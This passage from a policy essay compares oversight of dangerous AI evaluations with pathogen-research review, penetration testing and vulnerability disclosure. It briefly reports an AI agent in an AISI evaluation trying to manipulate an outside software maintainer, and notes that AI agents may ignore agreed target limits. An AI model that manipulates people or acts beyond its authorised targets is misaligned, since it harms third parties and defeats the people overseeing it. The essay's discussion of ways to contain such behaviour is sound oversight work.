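
The American experience suggests that definitions should be narrow. *Five Things* objects that the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy could include routine work, such as making a harmless microbe resistant to antibiotics. The policy applies only if the work could also cause serious harm, so it would probably not ban that experiment, but a scientist would still have to assess the potential harm and record the judgement. For AI, a narrow rule based on dangerous abilities would be hard to apply because evaluators often do not know what a model can do until they test it. A rule based on planned steps, such as removing safeguards, avoids this problem.

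Independent review is valuable because the people who choose risky work are often the least worried about it and may become attached to their projects. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a paper on the misuse of language technology, notes that ethics boards in machine learning usually review projects involving human subjects or annotators and rarely consider broader social effects. It describes a proposed Ethics and Society Review board that would examine research proposals before work begins.

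Such a board could wrongly refuse a test, and Bloomfield and colleagues point out that researchers find it hard to appeal the decisions of many existing review boards. This matters more for AI than for virology, because a developer may release a model untested if a board wrongly stops its evaluation, whereas society loses some knowledge when a pathogen experiment is wrongly stopped. Researchers should therefore be able to appeal a refusal quickly, or the developer should have to run a safer test before release.

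Oversight also needs more than conditions on research grants, because private companies pay for most advanced AI work. Voluntary promises are a poor substitute. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) observes that society does not rely on scientists' promises alone to protect people in medical studies or keep live Ebola virus contained. A law like the one behind the Federal Select Agent Program would apply regardless of who funds the work.

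Enforcing such a law takes staff. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models. *Five Things* cites a count of 145 people in the Commission's AI Office, fewer than a quarter of whom work directly on regulation and compliance. A national law also has little effect on someone abroad who downloads an open-weight model and trains it to be dangerous.

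Pathogen oversight is too slow to apply to AI unchanged. The US government took about 15 months to replace its previous policy. If a developer released a stronger model every three months, the new panel's 90-day review would finish just as the next model came out. Pannu and colleagues want developers and officials to update their risk thresholds regularly as test results come in. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends repeating reviews throughout a project, not only before it starts.

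Reviewers could save time by approving a type of test in advance, as long as they reconsider the approval when a much stronger model arrives.

### Penetration testing and vulnerability disclosure

Computer security offers two other patterns for oversight. In an authorised penetration test, the owner of a computer system hires people to attack it. A written agreement sets out which systems they may attack, when, and whom they must call if something goes wrong. In vulnerability disclosure, the practice behind the coordinated disclosure scheme for AI, a person who finds a flaw gives the software maker time to prepare a fix, often about 90 days, before publishing the details.

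| Feature | Authorised penetration test | Vulnerability disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work create the hazard? | No, it looks for existing flaws | No, but a report may contain a new method of attack |
| Can it spread after an accident? | Sometimes, through connected systems | Yes, if the details leak |
| Can anyone recall it? | Testers can stop and help repair the damage | Nobody can recall published details |
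| Who can do the work? | Many trained professionals | Anyone who finds a flaw |
| How is it contained? | By agreed limits, or by using a copy of the system | By secrecy until a fix is ready |
| How fast does the risk change? | With each major change to the system, so owners repeat the test | Quickly, once others find the flaw |
| Who pays? | The system's owner | The finder, or the maker through a reward |
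| Is there a defence? | Usually a fix | Usually a fix, though some users install it late |

Penetration testing is a better guide than virology for most hacking evaluations, with or without safeguards. Penetration testers must try to cause harm to measure a danger, and they protect outsiders by attacking only targets whose owners have agreed in writing. An evaluator could use a similar agreement that lists the permitted systems and a contact for each. Under such an agreement, the software maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to manipulate would have been off limits.

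The comparison fails if evaluators treat the AI agent as they would a human tester. A professional who attacks the wrong company can lose a career or face prosecution, and so has strong reasons to respect the agreement on permitted targets. An AI agent may ignore it. Evaluators therefore need technical limits that restrict the agent to those targets, and they should remain responsible for whatever it does.

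Vulnerability disclosure works well when an evaluation finds a specific software flaw, but less well when it finds an ability of the model. The developer can add a filter to its own product, but other developers' models may soon have the same ability.

Authorised attacks and flaw reporting don't help much in deciding whether to train a deceptive model, because the model does not exist yet and so has no owner to authorise an attack and no flaw to report. A review before the experiment, like the one for risky pathogen research, is the better starting point.
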